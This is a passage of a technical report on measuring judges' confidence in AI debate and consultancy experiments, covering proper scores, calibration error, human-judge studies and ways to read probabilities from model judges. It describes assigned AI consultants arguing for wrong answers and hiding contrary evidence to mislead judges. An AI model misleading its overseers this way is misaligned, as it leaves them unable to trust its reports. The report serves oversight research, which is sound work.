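*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts. For the log score, outcome uncertainty is 1 bit on balanced questions, and Kullback–Leibler divergences replace the squared gaps. The parts are only guaranteed to add up exactly to the original score when all the reports in each group are identical, so they no longer do if the experimenter puts 81% and 88% in one group.

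### Expected calibration error and its problems

Many papers instead describe calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the experimenter sorts judgments into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct judgments in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of judgments. Some papers square the gaps before averaging them. Here are 20 invented judgments in bins ten percentage points wide, the width that Michael and colleagues used.

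| Confidence | Judgments | Right | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 |
| 65% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 15 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0 |
| 85% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 15 |
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 |

The bins are equally large, so the ECE is the plain average of the gaps, 14 points or 0.14.

Suppose the experimenter chooses wider bins of 50–70%, 70–90% and 90–100%. The judge was right in five of the eight judgments in the lowest bin, or 62.5%, against an average confidence of 60%. In the middle bin they were right in seven of eight, or 87.5%, against 80%. The top bin still has a gap of 20 points. The ECE is now 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points, or 0.08. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, and the ECE is zero. The same judgments give different ECEs because, in a wide bin, underconfidence at one level cancels overconfidence at another.

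Narrow bins, by contrast, can make a well-calibrated judge look badly calibrated. With four judgments in a bin, the share right can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a judge who says 55% each time will show a gap of at least five points however well calibrated they are. Chance adds to these gaps, and they don't cancel out across bins because the ECE ignores their sign. A perfectly calibrated judge who made the 20 reports in the table would get an ECE of 0.16 on average, so the invented judge's 0.14 is no evidence of bad calibration. With 200 judgments spread the same way, a perfectly calibrated judge would still average about 0.05.

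Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated an image classifier that was perfectly calibrated by construction. Across a million simulations of 200 cases each, using 15 bins of equal width, the measured ECE was consistently well above its true value of zero. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates, and the best number of bins increased with sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the bias for both kinds of bin and used them to find the number of bins that should minimize it.

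A simple simulation is more useful than a better formula for debate experiments, which may have only a hundred sessions per condition. The experimenter keeps every reported confidence and simulates whether each judgment is right, using the reported confidence as the chance that it is. Repeating this a thousand times shows what ECE a calibrated judge would get from the same reports. This check matters most when comparing groups of different sizes. The four conditions of the 2023 study ranged from 76 to 154 sessions, so ECE's upward bias differed between them.

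*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes ECE's other weakness as blindness to resolution, which more data doesn't fix. Anyone who knows their overall accuracy can get an ECE near zero by stating that figure every time, like the judge who always says 80%.

### The constant-confidence baseline

A good benchmark is the *constant-confidence baseline*, the score a judge would have got by keeping all their verdicts but stating their overall accuracy as their confidence every time. A judge whose changes in confidence carry information should beat it.

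For a judge with accuracy a, the baseline Brier score is a(1 − a) and the baseline log score is a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). At 75% accuracy, these are 0.1875 and −0.81. The invented judge above was right in 15 of 20 cases and has a Brier score of 0.1875, the same as the baseline, so varying their probabilities between 55% and 95% did not improve it. Their log score is −0.84, slightly worse than the baseline, mainly because of the one mistake at 95%.

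The split explains the tie if we apply it to confidence instead of credence, replacing "A was right" with "the judge was right". The Brier score stays the same, but outcome uncertainty becomes a(1 − a), which equals the baseline score. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) concludes that, in general, a useful forecast must have more resolution than calibration error. The invented judge has 0.025 of each. They separated their cases to some extent, being right every time at 85% and only half the time at 65%, but their calibration error cancelled the benefit. Correcting their stated confidence might recover it, though with 20 judgments the whole pattern could be luck.

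The baseline uses the judge's accuracy on the same judgments it is scored on, which no judge knows in advance. This gives it a slight advantage in small samples. With 20 judgments, its Brier score is about 5% too low on average. Calculating the accuracy from the judge's other sessions removes most of that advantage. A judge who fails to beat the baseline may still give excellent verdicts. The failure shows only that a user would have done as well with those verdicts and one number for overall accuracy.

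Meteorologists often express such a comparison as a *skill score*, the proportion by which a forecast improves on its baseline. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) defines it as 1 − (Brier score / baseline Brier score), which equals (resolution − calibration error) / outcome uncertainty. A skill score is convenient for describing results but unsuitable for rewarding people. *Kairosis* (2024) notes that with two outcomes, it is strictly proper only if the baseline forecast is 50%.

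A baseline that depends on the judge's own accuracy is even easier to exploit. A judge who is certain and right every time scores 0 against a baseline of 0, and so shows no improvement. If the same judge deliberately chose the wrong answer in half the cases, with 50% confidence, their Brier score would rise to 0.125 and the baseline to 0.25. They would seem to beat the baseline by 0.125 despite being a much worse judge. The comparison measures what the confidence adds to the verdicts, so it should be reported alongside accuracy, not in place of it.

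### What to report

Proper scores are still unusual in machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. They found that accuracy was the most common measure for two-way classification at two of the conferences, and that fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss. A study of judges should report accuracy first, because most earlier work reports nothing else. Alongside accuracy, it should report one proper score for each protocol, with the score's formula, any limits on the reported probabilities, and, for reference, the score for always saying 50% and the constant-confidence baseline.

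A calibration curve shows where the judges were over- or underconfident, which an average score can't show. It plots the share of correct judgments against stated confidence, and each point should be labeled with its number of judgments. Three correct out of four at 95% confidence looks like serious overconfidence, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 19% to 99%. If the paper gives an expected calibration error (ECE), it should also state the bins and the ECE a calibrated judge would get with the same stated probabilities. Publishing the individual judgments, with anonymous labels for judge and question, lets others calculate measures the paper left out.

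All these numbers need confidence intervals. The usual formula makes the intervals too narrow because it treats every judgment as independent, when judgments by the same overconfident person or about the same misleading question are correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within groups. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

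The effect can be large in debates too. Suppose 20 judges make 20 judgments each, and the scores of any two judgments by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average score is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what the usual formula gives, so the 400 judgments carry about as much information as 138 independent ones.

Miller's formula handles one kind of group at a time, but each judgment in a debate study belongs to both a judge and a question. A standard extension adds the variance clustered by judge to the variance clustered by question, then subtracts the variance clustered by the combination of both, which would otherwise be counted twice. If several questions come from one story, the variance should be clustered by story instead of by question. When two protocols use the same questions, taking the difference in score on each question also removes much of the noise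 from differences in question difficulty. If the questions' average scores under the two protocols have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the comparison. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language model evaluations, calculates clustered and paired intervals.

With few judges, even clustered intervals tend to be too narrow, so a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much judges differ in skill, is a useful second check. Michael and colleagues fitted one to the verdicts of their 19 participants. The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy remained statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0487, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

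## What human judges' confidence has shown

Three studies scored human judges' probabilities under both protocols, and in all three the scores were better after debates than after consultancies. Some of that advantage came from judges picking the right answer more often after debates. People who judged debates about science fiction stories were mostly underconfident, while people who judged debates about COVID-19 were overconfident.

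### Debates about hidden stories

In Michael and colleagues' 413 sessions, the 19 judges also served as debaters, and six belonged to the research team. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, replaced the experts in some sessions. Judges saw the correct answer after every session so they could learn from their mistakes.

| Experts | Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE of final reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
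| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

The calibration curves for all rounds show that judges who were less than 90% confident were underconfident in human debates but overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in all four settings. Judges of human debates whose final confidence was 95% or higher were right 88% of the time. They were therefore wrong about one time in eight, while calibrated judges would have been wrong at most one time in twenty.

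These curves include only 24 human debates and 25 human consultancies that judges got wrong (own arithmetic from the published error shares), and the ECE spreads those mistakes over five bins. Using the reports from every round adds points to the curves but no new sessions. A judge who says 70% and then 80% for the same answer is right both times or wrong both times.

Michael and colleagues tested the difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy, but not the difference in ECE. If the sessions are treated as independent, the difference in ECE has a standard error of about 0.05 (own arithmetic), so a difference of 0.06 could easily be chance. The smaller number of consultancies also inflates their ECE slightly. If the reports were spread evenly over the bins, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an average ECE of about 0.07 in 96 sessions and 0.06 in 154.

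Timing is another problem, because the researchers did not assign sessions to the four settings at random. They collected human debates from February to August, but introduced consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, and some participants joined or left during that time. When regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of practice with human debates but were still learning to judge consultancies, which could have made consultancy look worse. But people who judged consultancies in the summer had often judged debates in the spring, which may have helped them. The researchers checked for such effects on accuracy but not on calibration.

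Khan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with language models as the experts. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and rated how persuasive each was without access to the story, and the researchers used the top-rated version. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their answers, without using the answer key. After five weeks of practice rounds, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 test questions without feedback.

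Half of the protocols gave the judge a finished transcript, and the other half let the judge ask questions. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In both forms of debate, they were underconfident and had better Brier scores than in consultancy. The calibration curves looked similar when the researchers included the practice rounds, for a total of 3,315 judgments, although the models and prompts had changed between rounds. The underconfidence is therefore unlikely to be due to the particular 47 questions used.

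### Claims people already had opinions about

From a survey of 650 people, Rahman and colleagues selected 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims such as "Men often have higher levels of antibodies than women once exposed to COVID-19." In both protocols, OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite reliable and unreliable web pages. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each protocol.

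| Protocol | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Both initial scores are worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, although more than 60% of the judges' answers were right. A calibrated judge can't score above 0.25, so these judges were badly calibrated before they read any arguments. The ratings below 50 account for only a small part of this. If they averaged 25, they added about 0.008 to the initial score (own arithmetic).

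Judges' final scores were slightly below 0.25 after debate and far above it after consultancy. Judges were overconfident after both, especially at ratings above 80. The difference between the final scores is unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming a typical spread of scores and a modest correlation between sessions by the same judge, the standard error would be about 0.026, and the difference is four times that (own arithmetic).

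The order of the sessions is a more serious concern. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with more practice. The two initial Brier scores are nearly the same, so the debate judges did not start out better calibrated, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Scoring only those 51 people's consultancies would remove the effect of selection but not of practice.

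Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 points in consultancies and 9.9 in debates. Some rise is expected, because this group excludes the judges whom the session persuaded to change their answer. But that can't easily explain why the rise was about twice as large in consultancies, since the two groups were nearly the same size, with 48 consultancy sessions and 47 debate sessions (own arithmetic).

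The likely reason is that most of these judges had heard an expert defend their mistake. In 39 of the 48 consultancies, the consultant had argued for the wrong answer that the judge already believed (this report's calculation). In a debate, every judge who starts out wrong hears an expert argue for the right answer.

Consultancy mostly misled judges with mainstream views. On a scale that counts confidence in a wrong answer as negative, these judges moved an average of 12.6 points away from the truth in consultancies and 15.3 points toward it in debates. Sceptics moved toward the truth in both, by 6.9 points in consultancies and 14.6 in debates.

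Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by giving each of their 507 participants only one session. They divided people among five conditions, including a plain debate and a consultancy, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Topics ranged from supersonic aircraft to mirror-image molecules. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028), and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The percentages imply that 92 people were in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that size, the final nine-point difference between them could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25, own arithmetic). The debate group also had more room to improve, because it started below 50%.

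Consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate, as it did for Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges. People were also overconfident after debates. Across the debate conditions that Carro and colleagues pooled, 28% of judges gave a final rating of 85 or more, and 75% of those judges were right. These judges were overconfident by at least ten points if the ratings are percentages, and by more if a rating of 0 means a guess. There were only about 60 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is roughly 63% to 84% (own arithmetic).

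### Do unsure judges gain more?

Debate might help judges more when they admit to being unsure. Carro and colleagues checked this by splitting people into less and more confident groups in several ways. In every split, the less confident group gained 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points more accuracy from debate, but none of the differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.15). The sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. If three in ten people change their answer, the standard error of the difference between two groups of about 110 is around 7 points (own arithmetic).

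The difference is much larger in the COVID-19 data. The rates at which Rahman and colleagues' judges switched answers imply that debate raised accuracy by about 20 points among those who began with a confidence rating of 40 or less, about 11 points for ratings between 40 and 70, and about 1 point for ratings above 70 (own arithmetic). Unsure judges had more room to improve because more of them began with the wrong answer. Among judges who started out wrong, the least confident were also more likely to switch to the right answer (62%, compared with 33% of the most confident).

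The standard error of the difference between the lowest and highest groups is about 8 points, without allowing for repeated sessions by the same judge. Together with the small difference in the other study, this difference makes it plausible that unsure judges gain more from debate, but neither experiment was designed to test that. If they do gain more, a judge's initial confidence helps predict whether a debate is worth the time, even when that confidence is badly calibrated.

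### What a consultant's silence is worth

When a judge asks a consultant for evidence against the consultant's own answer, the consultant usually says there is none, either because that is true or to hide the evidence. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and wants to win, so they are likely to reveal evidence that would settle the question. Khan et al. and Michael et al. both gave this difference as a main reason judges did worse in consultancies.

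An invented example shows how much difference it can make. Suppose a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, and strong contrary evidence exists only if that answer is wrong. If dishonest consultants manage to hide the evidence 90% of the time, the judge sees none in every session where the answer is right and in 90% of those where it is wrong. When no contrary evidence appears, the probability that the answer is right is therefore

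1 / (1 + 0.9) = 53%

In a debate where the opponent finds and quotes such evidence 80% of the time, the judge would miss it in only 20% of the sessions where the answer is wrong. The probability is then

1 / (1 + 0.2) = 83%

So a careful judge who starts at 50% goes to 53% after the silence in the consultancy, but to 83% after the same silence in the debate. A judge who went to 83% in both would be 30 points overconfident in the consultancy.

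The researchers' reading of the failed sessions supports this. In the 2023 study, judges failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 13 of the 25 consultancies they got wrong. Khan and colleagues found the same failure in 74% of the consultancies their judges got wrong. Human consultants in the 2023 study quoted more new text per round than a pair of debaters did, about 402 characters compared with 362, so the problem wasn't a lack of quotes. But the consultants chose which passages the judge saw.

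The sessions with GPT-4 offer a rough test of the explanation that opponents help by finding contrary evidence. GPT-4 was poor at this. Its debates contained about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human ones, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition. If the explanation is right, debate should have had little advantage here, and it had none in accuracy and almost none in ECE. In consultancies, judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to detect.

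Hidden evidence explains why judges are less accurate in consultancies, but it doesn't by itself explain overconfidence. A judge who understood how little the consultant's silence meant would stay near 50% and be well calibrated, so overconfident judges must also have failed to allow for the evidence they weren't seeing. Rahman and colleagues' judges finally agreed with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and 63% of those where the consultant was wrong (own arithmetic). Because a coin toss decided which side the consultant argued, such frequent agreement suggests that many judges took a one-sided case at face value.

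How much judges trust the consultant may also vary from person to person. Khan and colleagues found that judges differed much more in accuracy and Brier score when the consultant was wrong than in debates or when the consultant was right. This would make sense if the evidence can't settle the question and judges rely on their general level of suspicion instead. But some of the variation is chance, because each judge faced only about 11 wrong consultants. If every judge had the same 65% chance of correctly rejecting a wrong consultant's answer, their measured accuracies would still have a standard deviation of about 14 points. For debates, with about 23 per judge and an 88% chance of success, it would be about 7 points (own arithmetic).

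### When the adviser is usually right

Judges seem to have a similar problem with an adviser who chooses its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of this kind, in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people gave probabilities before and after talking to GPT-4 about difficult questions, on which it was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. That fits the hidden-evidence explanation, since those are the questions where a one-sided adviser leaves out the most important arguments.

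In the second study, people read long answers written by GPT-4 and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

In open consultancy, a judge can grow more confident in a wrong answer without making a mistake. A judge who gives 75% to every answer from a model with a 75% record will favour the wrong answer on a quarter of the questions and still be calibrated. But the participants in the second study saw the model's answer before they started their research, and further evidence lowers a calibrated judge's confidence in wrong answers on average. The rise that Recchia and colleagues found therefore means either that people had trusted the model too little at first or that their research misled them, for instance because they looked mainly for evidence that supported the answer.

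### Why some judges were too sure and others not sure enough

| Study | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Underconfident below 90%, overconfident above | Overconfident |
| Khan and colleagues | Underconfident | Worse Brier score than after debate |
| Rahman and colleagues | Overconfident, mainly above 80 | Overconfident, with a worse Brier score |
| Carro and colleagues | Overconfident at ratings of 85 or more | Confidence rose but accuracy did not |

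Judges in Khan and colleagues' study couldn't enter more than 95%, but they were underconfident even far below that cap, so the cap alone doesn't explain their underconfidence. In debates with a finished transcript, dropping the 35% of answers below 75% confidence raised accuracy from 88% to 94%, so about 77% of the dropped answers must have been right (own arithmetic). Judges had given those answers between 55% and 70% confidence, which was at least 7 points too low. The ban on entering 50% can't explain the underconfidence either, because it makes judges who are guessing look overconfident.

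The 95% cap may have hidden some overconfidence at the top of the scale. Michael and colleagues' judges could report up to 99% confidence, and they were right 88% of the time when they reported 95% or more. With the cap, they would have looked 7 points overconfident instead of as much as 11.

The difficulty of the task probably matters more. If people report about 80% confidence on average whether a task is easy or hard, they will look underconfident when they are right 88% of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, and overconfident when they are right 70% or 58% of the time, as in the two later studies. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. It fits the order of the results well, including the mixed pattern in the 2023 debates, where accuracy was 84%. Because consultancy judges are right less often than debate judges, the effect would also make them look more overconfident,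 even if both groups handled uncertainty equally well.

The topic could work in the same direction. Hardly anyone has an opinion about a plot they have never read, so whatever confidence the judges had came from the debate. People do have opinions about COVID-19, and Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident before the experts spoke. Debate reduced this overconfidence, so what remained should not be attributed to debate. Strong opinions can't fully explain overconfidence, though, because Carro and colleagues' participants were also too sure when they gave high ratings, on topics chosen to be unfamiliar.

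Those two studies also lacked the verified quotes that let judges in the story debates know the quoted words were really in the story. When a debater cited a web page, judges had to trust the debater's account of it, and in the COVID-19 study the page itself could be misinformation. Misplaced trust would lower judges' accuracy without lowering their confidence.

Differences between the judges are harder to assess. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice and were told to aim for good calibration, and the researchers had dropped nearly a third of the original group. Selecting judges who agree with one another probably raises accuracy, and if their confidence does not rise with it, they will look underconfident. The 2023 judges were also experienced, but they competed on a leaderboard that could reward exaggeration. Carro and colleagues' participants had only one session and no chance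 to learn how often they were wrong. All these differences fit the results, as does the difference in difficulty, so comparing the studies cannot separate their effects.

The idea that better debaters make judges more cautious fits the results less well. Claude Opus 4.5 was far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, yet its judges were overconfident at high ratings and GPT-4-Turbo's were not. Skill may still matter within a single task. In the 2023 study, where the human and GPT-4 debates used the same stories and many of the same judges, ECE was 0.11 with human debaters and 0.16 with GPT-4, although that difference is also within the range of chance.

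Difficulty seems the best single explanation, because it accounts for the differences between studies and much of the difference between protocols. It would be easy to test by giving the same judges easy and hard questions about stories, and easy and hard claims about a controversial subject, with one response scale for all of them. If the judges were underconfident on the easy items and overconfident on the hard ones in both subjects, difficulty would be enough to explain the disagreement. If they were overconfident even on the easy controversial claims, their prior opinions would be the more likely cause.

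## How to get probabilities from model judges, and why they are overconfident

An experimenter can get a probability from a model judge by reading the probability it assigns to "A" or "B" just before it writes one of them, by asking it to state a number, or by running it several times and counting its verdicts. These three methods can give different probabilities for the same model and debate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated in the probabilities it assigns to the answers and badly calibrated in the numbers it states, or the reverse, so researchers have to state which they measured.

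### Reading the token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. The experimenter ends the prompt where the answer should begin, so the next token is almost certain to be "A" or "B". Suppose the model gives "A" 90%, "B" 6% and everything else 4%. Dividing the 90% for "A" by the 96% total for the two answers gives a credence in A of about 94%.

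Software usually reports the natural logarithm of each probability. If these are a for "A" and b for "B", then

P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Researchers call this operation a softmax. The result depends only on the difference between a and b, and a difference of 3.9 gives 98%. The experimenter should check how much probability the other tokens have. If "A" has 3% and "B" has 1%, the formula still gives "A" 75%, although the model was probably about to write something else, such as a refusal.

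This method takes the least compute, one call and one token of output, but not every provider reveals the token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which compares how papers measure confidence, describes one study that had to estimate these probabilities from ten samples. It also describes a paper that did not say which prompt came before the token or where in the reply the researchers read it, so nobody can repeat the measurement.

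A model judge's probabilities typically bunch up near 0% and 100%, especially if the model reasons before it answers. By the time it answers, it has usually written something like "so A is better supported", and the answer token only repeats that conclusion. Suppose a judge would conclude A in seven attempts out of ten and B in the other three, each time putting 99% on the answer it reached. Its average credence in A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%, but any single attempt shows 99% for A or for B. The judge's uncertainty affects which line of reasoning it follows, and the answer token's probability doesn't reflect that.

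### Asking for a number

The second method is to ask the model to state a probability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models on four-choice questions, asks for an answer and a probability in a fixed format, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 100 means certain and 25 means a random guess. With two possible answers, a random guess would be 50.

Some replies will contain no usable number. *ConfidenceBench* scores these as a random answer given with 25% confidence, because dropping them would raise the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions. Debate experiments have the same problem. When Elasky and colleagues shortened the prompt for one judge, gpt-oss-20B, the share of debate verdicts their software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. When a judge chooses between two answers, the equivalent rule is to record 50% for each unusable reply and report how many there were.

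Any model can be asked to state a number, which takes only slightly more output than a verdict. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge scoring chatbot answers used 6 tokens for a bare score, 21 for a score with a 95% interval, and 287 for a score after step-by-step reasoning.

The confidence that models state is usually too high and given in round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of 5. If a judge never goes below 80%, the user can't tell when its answer is a guess. Landesberg's judge was overconfident in that its intervals were too narrow. Its 95% intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time.

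If the judge gives a separate probability for each answer, the experimenter can check that the two add up to 100%. *Hearsay or Fact?* also cites research in which models' probabilities for several candidate answers often added up to more than 100%. Dividing each probability by the total corrects the sum, but a judge that gives both answers 90% has probably not understood the question.

### Counting repeated verdicts

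The third method is to run the judge several times on the same transcript and use the share of verdicts for A as the credence in A. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, must be above zero for the runs to differ.

If the judge answers without reasoning, counting verdicts just uses more compute to estimate the token probability. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "A" a probability of 70% will choose it in about 70% of runs. Lower temperatures exaggerate the majority, and at 0.2 the same model would choose A about 99% of the time. Counting is more useful when the judge reasons first, because each run can follow a different line of argument. In the example above, ten runs would show the 7–3 split, which the token probability from a single run would not.

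With few runs, the result is noisy. If a judge chooses A 70% of the time in the long run, the share in eight runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and all eight will agree on A about 6% of the time. On average, this noise adds 0.7 × 0.3 / 8, or 0.026, to the Brier score. A unanimous vote for the wrong answer gets a log score of minus infinity. Adding one imaginary vote for each answer avoids this by turning 8 out of 8 into 9 out of 10.

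The more serious fault is that counting measures how consistent the judge is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Landesberg had a judge score each of four responses five times, for 500 prompts, and used the spread of the scores to measure doubt. The judge made slightly fewer mistakes on prompts where its scores varied more, the opposite of what a good measure of doubt would show. That correlation came from only five groups of prompts, so it could be due to chance.

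Counting verdicts across repeated samples also takes the most computing. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared stated confidence and repeated sampling with a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. The probe was better calibrated than either method and needed about a tenth of the computing, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of judgments to train on.

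### GPT-4-Turbo on the transcripts people had judged

Khan and colleagues published the first detailed evidence about model judges' confidence in debates in early 2024. They gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts that their human judges had seen and measured its confidence by its token probabilities for A and B. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in both debate and consultancy, with and without a human who questioned the experts. In the consultancies without a human questioner, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions. The human judges of the same debates had been underconfident.

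GPT-4-Turbo was somewhat better calibrated in debates where a human judge had asked questions. Khan and colleagues thought this was probably because the model could read the human's messages, which would reveal some of the human's opinion. Those debates are therefore a poor test of what the model can do alone.

Two details limit the comparison with people. Model judges were right less often, in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, compared with 88% and 78% for people, so a model with the same confidence as a person would look more overconfident. The researchers also took the token probabilities with the prompt they had used to select persuasive arguments, and the model's confidence may have been higher or lower when it judged.

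### Swapping the answers

Khan and colleagues had the model judge each debate twice, swapping the positions of the two answers and their debaters the second time. The arguments are the same, so a good judge should favour the same answer both times. If the verdict changes, the position of the answers must have decided it, and we would expect the judge's confidence to be near 50%.

The model was less confident on average when its verdict changed, but Khan and colleagues reported that in "25% of the total cases" it stayed more than 98% confident while reversing its decision. They did not make clear whether this means a quarter of all debates or a quarter of the reversals. The accuracy figures are consistent with both readings. A judge that reverses its verdict is wrong in exactly one of the two orders, so a judge with 76% accuracy could reverse itself in up to 48% of debates (own arithmetic).

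The judge is over 98% confident on these debates but right only half the time, so it is overconfident by at least 48 percentage points. If these debates were a quarter of all debates, they would add at least 12 points to the judge's average overconfidence. If the judge instead reversed itself in, say, 20% of debates and was this confident in a quarter of those, they would add only about 2.4 points.

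Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders corrects this fault. If the judge gives answer A 98% in the first order and answer B 98% after the swap, its credence in A was 98% and then 2%, which averages to 50%. The average has to follow each answer rather than its label, because a judge that always gives 98% to whatever is labelled "A" would otherwise still seem 98% sure.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures a judge's uncertainty by converting this average to entropy, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.14 bits at 98%. On several datasets of paired answers, this measure was better calibrated than standard confidence measures and better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The judges in these tests compared two responses without debaters.

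Averaging over both labellings could make even a judge that always picks the same letter useful. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Base, which is GPT-4 before it was trained as an assistant, to be better calibrated, but gave up on it because it always chose A. Suppose such a judge gives an answer a probability of 95% when it is labelled "A" and 15% when it is labelled "B". The plain average is 55%. If the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of whichever answer is labelled "A", averaging the log-odds removes the bias exactly and gives 65%. Nobody seems to have tried this with the base model, and its preference for A may have been too strong for averaging to help.

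Changing only the labels may not be enough in a debate. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments with model judges, GPT-4o's accuracy depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. The experimenter can reorder the finished speeches if both debaters write each round at the same time, but if the second debater has read the first one's speech, the experimenter has to run another debate with the speaking order reversed.

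In a consultancy, the judge may also favour whichever answer the consultant defends. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong ones (own arithmetic). Swapping labels doesn't correct this bias. Arnesen and colleagues also tried averaging the judge's results from two separate consultancies, one for each answer. A judge that always gives the defended answer 80% would then average 50%, but this method uses arguments for both sides, so it is no longer ordinary consultancy.

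Averaging has no effect on a judge that assigns 98% probability to the same wrong answer in both orders. A consistent judge is also not necessarily a good one. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) tested whether model judges changed their scores for programming attempts after edits that didn't affect the program's behaviour. DeepSeek lowered its score by more than 0.05 after 27 of 180 edits, and Claude after 1 of 129. Yet DeepSeek was the best of the judges at telling good attempts from bad ones, and Claude was the worst.

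### Stated and token probabilities on the same pairs

Landesberg compared two of the methods on 490 pairs of chatbot responses. In one, the judge wrote "A" or "B" and Landesberg took the token probabilities. In the other, the judge stated the probability that A was better. The response with the higher reference score counted as correct. Nobody argued for either response, so this was not a debate experiment.

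| Range of P(A) | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average gap over the five ranges was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. In the outer ranges, the token probabilities implied 97% or 98% confidence, but the judge was right only 61% to 69% of the time.

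These averages weight every range equally, regardless of how many pairs it contains, so they are not expected calibration errors. Most of the token probabilities fell in the outer ranges, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by the number of pairs would probably raise the average gap for token probabilities. The stated probabilities were also poorly calibrated. When the judge gave A about a 69% chance of being better, A was better less than half the time.

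Stated probabilities have also done badly in debates. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to use a judge's probabilities as a reward for training debaters on the hidden-story task. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo for probabilities directly, the answers were overconfident and poorly calibrated. They got their best calibration from the token probabilities for the debaters' names, but only after training the model further on human judgments. So Landesberg's result is a reason to try stated probabilities first, but it doesn't show that they are always better.

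### What newer oversight studies measured

Newer oversight studies provide less evidence about calibration than one might expect. Elasky and colleagues used models as recent as Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 as judges, but scored only the verdicts. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

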